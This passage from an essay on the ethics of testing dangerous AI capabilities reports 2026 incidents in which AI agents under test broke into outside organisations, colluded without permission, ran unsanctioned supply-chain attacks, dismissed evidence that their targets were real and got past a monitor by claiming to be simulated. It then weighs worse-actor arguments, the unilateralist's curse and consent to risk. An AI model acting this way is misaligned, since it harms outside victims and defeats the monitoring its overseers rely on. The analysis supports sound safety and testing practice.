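The six bad runs among the 141,006 in Anthropic's review also look like a rate, about one in 23,500. But the runs came from many different tests, and Anthropic selected them because Claude could have obtained internet access, though it may not have had a working connection in every one. The search also missed the January case. Applying AISI's 8% to the same number of runs would predict about 11,600 bad ones, far more than six, because the two figures measure different things.

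OpenAI's figures don show how often agents attack during tests. Of the 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 were attackers, but agents on the board could recruit one another, and many others may have taken the same test without finding the board. For Meta and Google, the public record includes a few incidents but not the number of tests.

### A test with no outside victims

AISI (2026), *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, published in September, describes a different kind of test. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people then install. According to The Next Web, Astra carried out such an attack on targets outside its permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, without being asked to. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. As in July, AISI had switched off the filters against hacking, but this time every target was simulated, so AISI learned how the model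 would behave without exposing anyone to an attack.

The result also qualifies OpenAI's more reassuring findings. In its safety documentation for Astra, OpenAI reported that the model stayed within its authorised scope better than Sol and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This result and OpenAI's findings may both be right. Astra may overstep less often in ordinary work and more often in hacking tasks, or it may finish attacks that Sol would have started but failed to complete.

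Anthropic has used simulations to study behaviour too dangerous to provoke on the internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company trained a model on 80 exercises that let it earn rewards by cheating. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its environment, attacked outside companies and tampered with its own reward. The computers it attacked were all invented by another AI model. Training a model to behave worse is normally riskier than measuring an existing one, but this experiment endangered fewer people than the routine measurements at Irregular.

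Simulations are less convincing than real events. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly writing that their surroundings were simulated, so they might have stopped on the real internet. But during the original incident, Mythos 5 had also written that its surroundings were simulated, when they were real.

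A tester could have thought of a hacking exercise with mixed signs of realism and no permitted solution without waiting for an accident, but Anthropic admitted that it had never tried one. This weakens the argument that testers knew what to simulate only because something had gone wrong first, though Anthropic did base its scenarios on the year's incidents.

### Models used internally without safeguards

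Before 2026, most public safeguards protected outsiders from a developer's customers. AISI wrote in August that capable agents in "an internal research or privileged-access setting" could also cause harm by going beyond what anyone has authorised. METR had similarly argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before release.

OpenAI acknowledged that some of its internal tests lacked the protections that its customers' models had. It later found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI's automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, were also not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

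To see a model's full ability, testers still have to switch off the filters that block attacks. But they can keep a monitor that ends a run when the agent leaves its permitted targets, since this doesn't limit what the agent can do against those targets. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Anthropic is building controls to keep staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

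Monitors make mistakes too. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's claims to be in a simulation. Anthropic says that its live monitors, which can block an action, reliably catch such behaviour.

### Pauses and repairs

The incidents did make testers stop some of their work, although most of it resumed within weeks.

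| Who | What stopped | When | What has resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All hacking tests | 23 July | Internal and outside tests, by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training exercises for unreleased models | For several weeks after the incidents | Most training, by 31 August, but some exercises were still on hold |
| AISI | All related tests, and internal access to its most capable models | 28 July | Tests of new models, including Astra, by September |
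| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models meant for release | For two weeks, announced on 18 August | Some work gradually, under new controls |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Still on hold on 26 August | The run itself, on 28 August |

Forlini (2026) reported OpenAI's pause and its new security rules in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. In August, OpenAI also said a significant number of other projects would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure systems. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported that it had restarted its largest run. It paused work with its most capable models again in September, which suggests the first repairs were not enough.

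Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to run tests without internet access by default, and to check this before each test. Testers should also confirm that the task can be solved, tell the model which systems it may attack, and monitor it throughout. Anthropic wants limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access may turn out to be false.

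AISI now requires a specific reason for connecting a test to the internet, and has been building monitors that can block an agent's actions as they happen. On 1 October it published an update on these changes and the remaining work.

Some repairs helped people outside the AI companies. OpenAI's agents found a flaw in a widely used program, and OpenAI reported it to the program's maker. Anthropic's models broke into organisations that did not notice, and Anthropic told the ones it could reach, though they would have been safer without the break-ins.

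### How large the risk is

A critic of exploration can point out that developers and governments proposed these tests as a safeguard, and that the organisations running them are among those most likely to call themselves careful. Some of the missing precautions would also have been easy to take. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Removing those 198 tasks, or letting agents give up safely, might have prevented much of the attack.

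Anthropic's experiments support the critic here. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of attempts. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a direct instruction reduced it to zero. When staff gave the internal research model a way to abandon its task without penalty, it abandoned the task in every re-run that started from the point where its original target had failed. The safety of the people at risk in 2026 therefore depended partly on better instructions, which nobody had written.

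Defenders of testing reply that the known damage was small and the discovery was important. OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot" and wrote that many other models, including open ones, would soon be as capable. On that view, Hugging Face was fortunate that its first such attack came from a company that would help repair the damage. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. One of the three outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, also called the attack a major warning shot, but added that it might be the last one.

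The critic concludes that A, the expected harm of exploration, is much higher than the testers assumed when they believed their environments were sealed. The defender concludes that A was modest even in a bad year and should be lower now that testers have learned from their mistakes.

The small damage so far is weaker evidence for the defender than it seems, because A is an average that includes rare disasters. The table of incidents covers about eleven break-ins or attempted attacks, counting each organisation reached by Anthropic's and Google's models separately. None was a disaster, but if each incident had the same independent chance of becoming one, that record would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a chance as high as 24% per incident. The real chance is probably far lower, but eleven incidents are too few to show that. More capable models could also do more damage if the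 same things went wrong.

The record is probably incomplete as well. Anthropic found its first three cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and its first search missed a fourth. Most of what is known comes from the testers. The outside investigators had six days at OpenAI, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised OpenAI for allowing access only on very restrictive terms. METR wants independent investigators to trace such incidents to their causes, including particular training runs, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic's agreement with METR allows eight weeks and can be extended.

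Part of what the testers learned was how to run tests safely, which benefits only people who intend to keep testing. A repair that halves the risk of every later test lowers A, but a developer that never ran the tests would not have had that risk at all. Companies also now know that agents may cooperate without permission, attack outsiders to finish a task and explain away the evidence that their targets are real. The defender can properly count this knowledge as a benefit of exploration, because it could help companies protect people who use ordinary products.

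But the most useful comparison for premise 4 is between live and simulated tests, rather than between testing and doing nothing. AISI studied similar behaviour in July and September, both times with the hacking filters off, but only the July test exposed real people to the agents. A tester who wants a live internet connection therefore has to try to get the same answer from a simulation first, and then show that the extra realism is worth the extra risk. None of the testers whose tests went wrong in 2026 has published such a comparison for those tests. In the cases at Irregular, the connection was a mistake, so nobody had weighed its risks.

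## Whether a worse alternative actor justifies the act

If a tester weighed those risks and correctly concluded that its test would prevent more harm than it caused, that would support premise 4. Premise 5 is the further claim that the tester may expose other people to the risk, or even must, because somebody worse would otherwise explore the capability first. People who sell or design weapons often give the same reason. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, saying in 2002 that closing the country's defence industry would mean that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply".

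### George and the keener chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams invented the best-known example. In *Against Utilitarianism*, abridged from an essay he published in 1973, a man called George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and cannot find work, and his family is suffering. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but if he refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research "with greater zeal".

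Utilitarians judge an act by its effect on everyone's well-being, so they would tell George to accept the job and would find the answer obvious. Williams doubted that this answer was right, let alone obvious. In the full essay, published in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), he objected that utilitarians leave out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does". They hold George as responsible for what his replacement does as for what he does himself, since George could have prevented it.

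In a second example, a traveller called Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, but he denied that Jim's refusal would make Pedro shoot, because Pedro has intentions of his own. If the captain told Jim "you leave me with no alternative", he would be lying.

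Williams's deeper objection concerned integrity, meaning living by the commitments that make someone who they are. George's revulsion at the job expresses his belief that the work is wrong. If he treats it as just another unpleasant feeling to weigh, like a headache, he has stopped taking his own moral views seriously. This explains why George's choice is hard even if taking the job would clearly have better consequences. But he cannot use the objection to decide when to refuse, and it is difficult to apply to a company, which has no feelings to be alienated from.

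### Glover on making no difference

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover answered the excuse differently in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He accepted that consequences decide what we should do, but argued that the weapons scientist has usually miscounted them. Even if somebody else would take the job, accepting it and refusing it may have very different total consequences.

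A scientist who refuses to do weapons research can look for useful work that his replacement might never have done. If he refuses on principle, he may make the research slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who accepts, intending to work as slowly as he can get away with, will have to deceive his employer every day and may find it hard to keep the dishonesty out of the rest of his life. Glover also warned about "spirals", in which each person's choice makes others more likely to make the same choice, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Refusals could spread in the same way.

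Glover admitted that these effects will not always be enough. An obscure scientist with a large, poor family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job. Glover did not think the scientist should refuse just to keep his hands clean, since other people may suffer as a result. He thought we can admire the character of someone who cannot bring himself to shoot one villager and still think that person made the wrong decision.

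Glover also attacked the excuse that a person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no bandit has noticeably harmed anybody, yet the whole village goes hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his share of the damage, which is one lunch. He distinguished this from an election, where one more vote for a candidate who has already won changes nothing.

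### Wisor's problem of worse actors

Scott Wisor, then a philosopher at the University of Birmingham, thought that nobody had treated the problem systematically. He gave it a definition in *The moral problem of worse actors* (2014). Somebody faces the problem when:

- they would normally have strong moral reasons not to do something;
- a morally worse actor intends to do it if they do not;
- the results would then be much worse;
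- they can easily and reliably foresee both of these things;
- only one actor can do it at a time.

For example, Captain Responsible receives an order to raid a village that he believes is no threat. If he leads the raid, a handful of people will die. If he refuses, Captain Reckless will lead it and kill hundreds.

Wisor also discusses the Canadian oil company Talisman, which around 2000 was a minority partner in a consortium in Sudan. The Sudanese government was spending its oil revenue on a civil war. Under pressure from human rights campaigners, Talisman sold its share to an Indian company, which Wisor describes as less likely to follow good security, environmental and labour practices, and less susceptible to campaigners. The oil kept flowing, and Canada lost some of its influence over the Sudanese government.

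Wisor rejects the view that certain acts are wrong whatever anybody else would do. He supposes that George's refusal leads to a new weapon that kills hundreds of millions of people. If George could easily foresee this, Wisor thinks, a moral theory that gave it no weight would be hard to believe.

Others hold that only results matter. Wisor asks them to imagine a commander under orders to massacre 1,000 innocent villagers. If the commander refuses, his deputy will kill the same 1,000 and also break one other person's finger. Judged by results alone, the commander has a duty to lead the massacre in order to save a finger, which Wisor considers absurd. A defender could reply that the villagers die either way, so the finger really is all that is at stake. But the commander would still have a duty to do the killing, and that is the part few people can accept. (For anyone who thinks a finger too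 trivial to count, Wisor offers a version with one additional death.)

Wisor's own view lies between the two. The reasons against an act still count, but the prospect of a sufficiently worse replacement can outweigh them, making the act permissible or even obligatory, though still "morally objectionable". He contrasts this with self-defence, where the attacker has given up his protection against force and the defender has nothing to make up for. He also holds that it may be permissible, but cannot be obligatory, for a decent person to commit the most terrible acts to keep out somebody worse. If he is right, the duty to explore in the stronger form of premise 5 does not extend to such acts, even where they are permissible.

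Nobody can be sure what a replacement would do, so Wisor gives the risk of a worse replacement less weight the more uncertain it is. Suppose the United States wants to stop supporting an abusive government and thinks there is a 40% chance that another country will support it instead. That country would let promising peace talks collapse, which might mean decades more fighting. Wisor would still give this possibility some weight because so much is at stake.

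Suppose acting does one unit of harm, and there is a 40% chance that a replacement steps in if you refuse. If the replacement would do ten units of harm, refusing leads to four on average, so acting is better. If the replacement would do only two, refusing leads to 0.8 on average and is better, even before counting the moral reasons against the act. Wisor gives no formula, and he admits that he has not said how much worse the replacement has to be.

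### What the person who acts still owes

Because the act remains objectionable, Wisor assigns four responsibilities to whoever does it. These responsibilities make it harder to use the excuse that a worse actor would otherwise do it, which helps outsiders tell who is using it sincerely.

Wisor starts with integrity, which he understands more broadly than he thinks Williams does. George is also committed to his family and to preventing the worst weapons, so refusing the job does not automatically preserve his integrity. Wisor looks at what George does over the years. George may keep his integrity if he takes the job reluctantly, but he has lost it if he collects promotions and bonuses and then moves to an even worse weapons maker. Similarly, an oil company might sincerely believe that it should stay in one or two badly governed countries, but Wisor would not believe a company that signed contracts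 with many abusive governments and each time claimed that some unnamed competitor would be worse. He wants institutions that rely on this excuse to have public procedures for identifying their most objectionable acts and explaining how they will reform or compensate for them.

The next responsibility is to say openly that the act is bad and that one would prefer that nobody did it. This gives others a standard for judging what the speaker does later. An employee may find this responsibility hard to meet. *George the Chemist* (Talanker, 2021) discusses a version of the story in which George is advised to hide his opinions so that he gets the job instead of someone more eager. If he speaks up, he may not get the job and so couldn't keep that person out. Companies usually have more freedom to speak.

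Wisor also asks for what he calls regulation, both of one's own conduct and of everyone else's. Captain Responsible has to lead the raid with as little violence as he can, and in some professions a person may have to undermine the work deliberately. The actor should also work for rules that make such dilemmas rarer. If the state banned chemical weapons, George would not have to consider how fast his replacement would work. Where most countries will not agree to a rule, Wisor suggests that a few could adopt it and penalise the others. A country with large financial markets could also impose it on every foreign company that wants to sell shares there.

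Finally, the actor owes compensation to the people it harms, even if the next in line would have harmed them more. Captain Responsible must make sure the villagers receive compensation, and George might have to give part of his salary to organisations that help war survivors. A company that pulls out for moral reasons may also owe something to the people its successor harms, though less than if it had stayed and harmed them itself, while companies that never operated there owe those people nothing.

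Some critics will say the choice is rarely so stark, since the captain could warn the villagers, persuade other officers to oppose the raid or arrest his second in command. Wisor agrees that there are better and worse ways to stay or leave, but thinks an oil company must still either provide revenue to a genocidal government or not.

Wisor worries more about giving bad actors an excuse. A company could encourage even worse competitors to enter its market, to look good by comparison. He replies that people already use this excuse, and that his four responsibilities should make the problem less common. That isn't entirely reassuring, because an excuse works better once respectable people accept it. He also considers whether decent people might get used to doing bad things, and concedes that nobody should promote his approach if it had that effect on a large scale.

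Opponents of abolishing Britain's slave trade used this excuse, saying that other nations would simply expand theirs. According to Wisor, the prime minister, William Pitt, first disputed that prediction, arguing that the French were busy with a rebellion in their main slave colony and that other countries lacked the capital. He then asked how anyone would ever end such an evil if each nation waited for all the others to agree.

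### MacAskill's conditions and Gardner's arms dealer

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that replaceability can count strongly in favour of a controversial job. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), he argues that for somebody who wants to do good, it is often ethically better to earn a lot in a controversial industry and give much of it away than to earn less in a harmless one. People usually object that controversial careers harm others, but MacAskill thinks this objection fails under either of two conditions.

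One is that nobody ends up worse off than they would have been if the replacement had acted. His example is an engineer who joins a petrochemical company in order to donate her salary. Carbon emissions harm everyone slightly, so if she causes no more emissions than her replacement would have, her decision leaves nobody worse off and benefits the people who receive her donations. Jim's choice also leaves nobody worse off, because the villager he shoots was going to die anyway.

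MacAskill acknowledges that this condition often fails, because a different person in the job would harm different people. A trader who speculates on wheat makes different trades than her replacement would, so someone may go hungry who would otherwise have been spared. Her choice can still be preferable if it meets his other condition, which is that she foresees the harm but does not intend it, and brings about a significantly greater good.

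How much good she has to do depends on whether she does less harm than her replacement would. In MacAskill's comparison, she is like someone who diverts a runaway train from five people towards one if she does less harm. If she does as much harm or more, she is like an air force that bombs an ammunition factory to end a war early, knowing that some civilians will die. In the second case, the benefit has to be much larger than the harm, so saving 101 people would not justify killing 100 civilians.

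MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them less efficient than another manager would have, and used his profits to save 1,200 Jews. But MacAskill does not defend careers such as contract killing in this way, and for the sake of argument he grants Williams that George has a strong reason to refuse.

Some philosophers would reject MacAskill's comparison with the replacement because they believe that each of us has more reason to avoid committing a wrong than to prevent an equal wrong by someone else. The legal philosopher John Gardner sets out this position in *Complicity and Causality* (2007), though he leans against it. He thinks that preventing wrongdoing is everyone's business, whoever the wrongdoer is.

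Even so, Gardner finds the arms dealer's excuse lame. The dealer must justify his own sales, and the sales his competitors would have made do not offset them. He can cite those other sales as a justification only if he sold arms in order to prevent them, which hardly any arms dealer does.

Gardner's requirement is also a problem for MacAskill's trader, who went into finance to raise money for the poor, not to stop somebody else from making more damaging trades. Her donations may justify the harm she does, but on Gardner's account she cannot also subtract the harm her replacement would have done. So her donations have to outweigh all the harm from her trades, not just the part her replacement would have avoided.

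### Why exploration rarely keeps a rival out

None of these works discusses the exploration of dangerous AI capabilities, so the application to it here is this reference's own.

George can keep the keener chemist out by taking the job because there is only one, but exploring a dangerous capability leaves rivals free to explore it too. OpenAI's tests of Astra did not stop Moonshot or Z.ai from training a model with the same abilities. Wisor limits his problem to cases where a worse actor's conduct "can be blocked by doing the same action", so it usually does not apply to exploration.

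Wisor leaves out two kinds of case that more closely resemble exploring dangerous AI capabilities. In a war zone with many arms traders, each extra sale can mean more weapons and more deaths, so a trader who sells first prevents nothing. Accidents during AI tests add up in the same way. The second kind is harm that any one of many actors could cause, as when hundreds of companies are ready to dump waste in a river and one load would ruin it. A dangerous capability can spread this way, since only one developer has to publish a model that has it.

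Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful actor does 10 units of harm by exploring a capability and that a rival with the same capability will do 100. If exploring kept the rival out, as George's taking the job does, the total harm would fall from 100 to 10. If it doesn't, the total rises to 110, minus any harm that the findings help people avoid. Exploring is then worthwhile only if the findings prevent more than a tenth of the rival's harm. A more harmful rival makes protection more valuable, but in that case only the protection actually provided can justify the careful actor's own 10 units.

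If ten developers each add a small chance of an accident, each is responsible for its own share, even if nobody would notice the difference when one of them stopped. A developer might reply that its tests hardly change the total danger because many others are running them, but Glover's bandits could say the same. The developer may be right that a rival will have the capability on the same date regardless, but its own tests would still add to the risk from testing.

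MacAskill's first condition also fails, because accidents can harm people whom the rival might never have harmed. The organisations that models broke into during the 2026 tests are the obvious examples. A defender of testing could reply that each organisation faced a small risk from tests and a larger one from future attackers, so all of them could expect to gain. This argument is reasonable but weaker than MacAskill's, because his engineer's decision exposes nobody to a risk of ending up worse off, whereas a tester would be gambling on other people's behalf, which raises the question of their consent.

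The condition about side effects is easier to meet, since the testers did not intend to harm anyone. But a test that escapes creates a new danger instead of diverting an existing one, so it is closer to the bombing than to the runaway train. The protection the test gives must therefore be much greater than the harm it risks. MacAskill also assumes that his trader would move to a harmless job if it paid as well. A tester with the same attitude would use a simulation whenever one could give the same answer as the real test.

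Gardner's point about the arms dealer also suggests asking whether developers would stop if the worse rival disappeared. Joseph Rotblat did when he left the Manhattan Project. thezvi asked Amodei much the same question about a pause that everyone joined. A developer that would carry on anyway, for revenue or out of scientific curiosity, cannot use the rival to justify its work, though its findings may still protect people. Public testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute can answer the question more easily because they have no model to sell.

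Exploration can also influence rivals by example. Williams dismissed this effect in George's case because George is too obscure for anyone to copy, but leading AI companies are well known. When one of them runs a well-monitored hacking test on the live internet, a less careful company may feel entitled to run one with no monitoring. Its situation would be different enough that the precedent would not really apply, but Williams recognised that people follow such precedents anyway. The careful company would then have contributed to the carelessness it gave as its reason for acting.

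A developer that doesn't keep a worse actor out should still accept Wisor's four responsibilities. If someone who prevents a worse actor from doing harm owes the victims compensation, someone who prevents no such harm should owe at least as much.

Amodei and OpenAI have gone some way towards two of them by saying publicly that the race is dangerous and asking for rules that would bind everyone. Compensation would mean paying the organisations that their tests damaged, including any that never noticed. The $1 billion OpenAI promised to defenders of infrastructure does not count, because it is not meant for the people the company's tests harmed.

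Integrity may be the hardest for a company to demonstrate. Anthropic pointed to less careful developers when it dropped its pledge to pause, and OpenAI's rules let it lower some safeguards in response to a rival's release. Any one of these decisions might be right, but a company that justified all its compromises this way would resemble the oil company with a contract in every dictatorship. Wisor's remedy would be for the company to publish a list of each time it has relied on its rivals' conduct and what it did to make up for it. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model would count in its favor.

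### When a careful actor does keep others out

Repairing a software flaw comes closest to taking George's job, because the careful actor removes something that a worse one would have used. Once Mozilla has fixed a flaw in Firefox and users have installed the fix, no attacker can use that flaw against them, however powerful the attacker's model is. The updated software for checking DNA orders has a similar effect at the companies that install it.

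Finding a flaw doesn't keep attackers out until users have installed the fix, and GLM-5.3 could build attacks from published fixes before then. Each fix also closes only one flaw, so rivals can still develop the ability to find others. Developers who defend their work by saying a worse actor would have done it anyway should therefore apply that defense only to particular flaws, after the fixes have reached users, and not to the capability as a whole.

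Individual jobs and contracts can also fit Wisor's definition. Suppose an AI company will hire one outside firm to test a model's hacking ability, and the only other bidder is known for careless containment. A careful firm that takes the contract keeps the careless one out, and it can insist on an isolated test environment. If it bid in order to keep the other firm out, it also meets Gardner's condition. The argument is weaker for a researcher who joins a company short of skilled staff, because the company may hire both her and the more reckless candidate. MacAskill's case for replaceability likewise depends on there being more applicants than jobs.

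The largest claim of this kind is that a developer who explored superintelligence by building it first could stop everyone else from building it, which would keep worse actors out completely. The developer would need a long enough lead to act before others caught up, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would let the winner dominate anyone. The developer would also have to control the system. If it failed to, it might do as much harm as the rival it feared, and there might be nobody left to compensate.

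## Who may decide to put others at risk

A developer that built superintelligence to keep worse actors out would be risking everyone's life on its own judgement. Ordinary tests raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A surgeon who is right that an operation would help a patient still needs the patient's permission. A tester may correctly judge that a test is worth its risk and still have no right to impose that risk on other people.

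### When the most optimistic actor decides

Suppose ten independent groups could each publish a method that makes models much better at hacking, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group studies the question honestly and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one publishes. A single publication is enough to cause the harm because nobody can take the method back.

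Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The curse resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. In their model, everyone wants the common good, but each actor's estimate of a step's value includes a random error. If the step is moderately harmful, with a true value one standard deviation of that error below zero, one actor alone would wrongly take it 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor takes it rises to about 50% with four actors and 82% with ten.

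In 1859, the landowner Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits sent to Australia, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits there, and it took only one who thought they would do little harm.

AI developers read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so they are not fully independent. If all ten groups made exactly the same mistakes, the chance of a wrong publication would stay at 10%, so for real developers it is probably between 10% and 65%. But shared mistakes also make agreement among developers weaker evidence that a step is safe.

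One of the three kinds of remedy Bostrom and colleagues offer is for the groups to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, though this may not produce agreement, and the evidence itself is sometimes dangerous to share. Another, for a group that cannot consult the others, is to correct its own estimate of the step's value by assuming that all the others have considered the step and decided against it. In one version of the model, a lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero, but each of four actors should wait until its estimate is one standard deviation above zero.

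The last remedy is to obey a common decision, such as a law or a majority vote, while still disagreeing with it ("comply in action, defy in thought"). In the example, a majority would approve publication only if at least six of the ten groups were wrong at once, which has about a 0.015% chance of happening if their errors are independent. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could agree on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, the next year.

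Requiring everyone to agree would make it too easy to block good decisions. If publishing were good and each of ten groups independently had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, at least one would veto it 65% of the time. An AI treaty that needs every country's signature has the same weakness.

Who votes also matters. A vote among groups able to take the step leaves out anyone who thought it a bad idea and so never developed the ability. A vote among frontier AI developers would exclude researchers who refused to build frontier models, along with everyone else the models might harm. Bostrom and colleagues raise the possibility of letting everyone affected vote, but leave the question open.

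The main objection is that deferring to others can block good work. Bostrom and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg, who gave the press secret documents about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought this was wrong. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. It argues that people already face heavy pressure to conform, and that another reason to defer would slow progress in most fields.

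Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also think scientists once deferred too much but now win prizes for being first, so there is less timidity for the unilateralist's curse to offset. AI companies have even more to gain from being first. The essay itself accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution, and hacking methods are close to weapons technology.

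A commenter on the essay suggested the rule "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Under that rule, an employee could still argue publicly that a planned test was unsafe. Leaking evidence that a test is unsafe is harder to classify because the leaker acts alone. But a leak usually lets more people take part in the decision, whereas running the test makes the decision for them.

### What people exposed to a risk are owed

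Even a fair vote among developers on whether to run a test would exclude others it might harm, such as a hospital whose computers it might reach. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether, if a harm would violate someone's rights, imposing a slight risk of that harm violates them too. If it always does, nobody may drive through a town, because driving puts other people there at slight risk.

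The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) finds no satisfactory answer in the usual moral theories to the question of who may decide to put others at risk. Requiring everyone's actual consent would give each resident a veto over every driver. Adding up expected harm avoids that problem but ignores how the risk is distributed. By that measure, giving one person a 90% chance of death is better than giving a hundred people a 1% chance each, because 0.9 expected deaths is fewer than one.

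The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has a better proposal. He argues that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that fair exchanges can override this right. For example, drivers endanger one another, and in return each is allowed to drive. Exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

Tests of hacking ability can meet this condition for some people. A test at Anthropic puts Firefox users at a small risk but may also make their browser safer. The person whose private information Claude read during a test in January got no comparable benefit, and people in that position are not free to run dangerous experiments on Anthropic in return.

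Compensation can make such exchanges fairer. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* examines it under contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject the principles that allow it. Before a test, everybody may expect to gain on balance, so nobody has grounds to object. It is then hard to explain why the eventual victim deserves compensation. The paper treats this as a serious fault in judging risks only beforehand. A developer that defends its tests by saying everyone gains on average is judging them beforehand, and still owes an answer to anyone the tests harm. Wisor also counts compensation as part of what someone owes for choosing a lesser evil.

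Hansson also asks who decides, who benefits and who bears the risk. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025), which applies his method to blockchains, warns that people who decide and benefit without sharing the danger tend to take more risks and are harder to hold to account. AI developers share some of the danger, since they can lose customers or be sued after an accident. But outsiders bear much of the loss when a test goes wrong, even though developers keep most of the profit from a successful model.

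### Permission in security testing

Professional hackers, whom companies hire to find weaknesses by breaking into their systems, have a workable rule about consent. Before starting, they get the owner's permission and a defined scope, which usually lists the systems, dates and methods allowed. Simon Blanchette points out in an article on the Hugging Face break-in that permission to test one network does not cover a third party's. OpenAI could therefore authorise an attack on its own computers but not on anyone else's, even with good intentions.

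A human tester who finds a way from the client's network into a supplier's is expected to stop. Blanchette thinks an AI agent may treat the boundary between the two networks as another obstacle to get past.

Consent works here because the tester knows whose systems are at risk. When containment fails, an agent may attack someone the tester could not have known to ask. The tester must therefore either contain the test so well that outsiders face almost no risk, or find outsiders who agree to take part. Many companies already give hackers standing permission to look for flaws, within published limits, through "bug bounty" programmes. An AI developer that needed real targets could pay companies for similar permission, although that would not settle whether their customers accepted the risk to their data.

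### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. They used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members. Users post an opinion for others to argue against and give a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind, which makes persuasion easy to count.

The researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments without saying that AI had written them, which the forum's rules prohibited. Some were written as if by a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The AI wrote one group of comments from the post alone. Another group came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For a third, a separate model guessed details such as age, sex and politics from the user's posting history, so that the reply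 could be tailored to the person. The researchers falsely told that model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent.

According to the researchers' draft, the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it was over. They apologised for breaking the rules, but wrote that the topic's "high societal importance" had made such a study crucial.

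This is close to the argument for exploring first, since manipulators could run the same experiment and would not report it. The researchers also had a reason for secrecy, because people who knew they might be arguing with a machine would probably have responded differently.

The moderators complained to the university and told the forum's members in April 2025. They pointed out that OpenAI had already tested persuasion with old posts from the same forum, showing the models' replies to recruited testers instead of posting them there. That method is less realistic, but it does not deceive anyone who came to the forum for a conversation. The moderators also said that the researchers had switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without going back to the ethics committee.

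Before the experiment, the university's ethics committee advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and follow Reddit's rules, but the advice was not binding. The university at first issued a formal warning to the lead researcher but defended publication, calling the insights important and the risks minimal. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews.

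The question might have been important enough to justify asking the moderators for an exception, but that did not entitle the researchers to make one themselves. If the moderators had refused, the researchers could have looked for another forum or recruited volunteers, though the study would have been somewhat less realistic.

### A judge with something to gain

The Zurich researchers stood to gain a publication, while a company deciding whether it has a duty to build frontier AI may stand to gain billions of dollars, and its staff often own shares. The people making that decision can be sincere and still judge poorly, because people examine an argument less closely when they like its conclusion.

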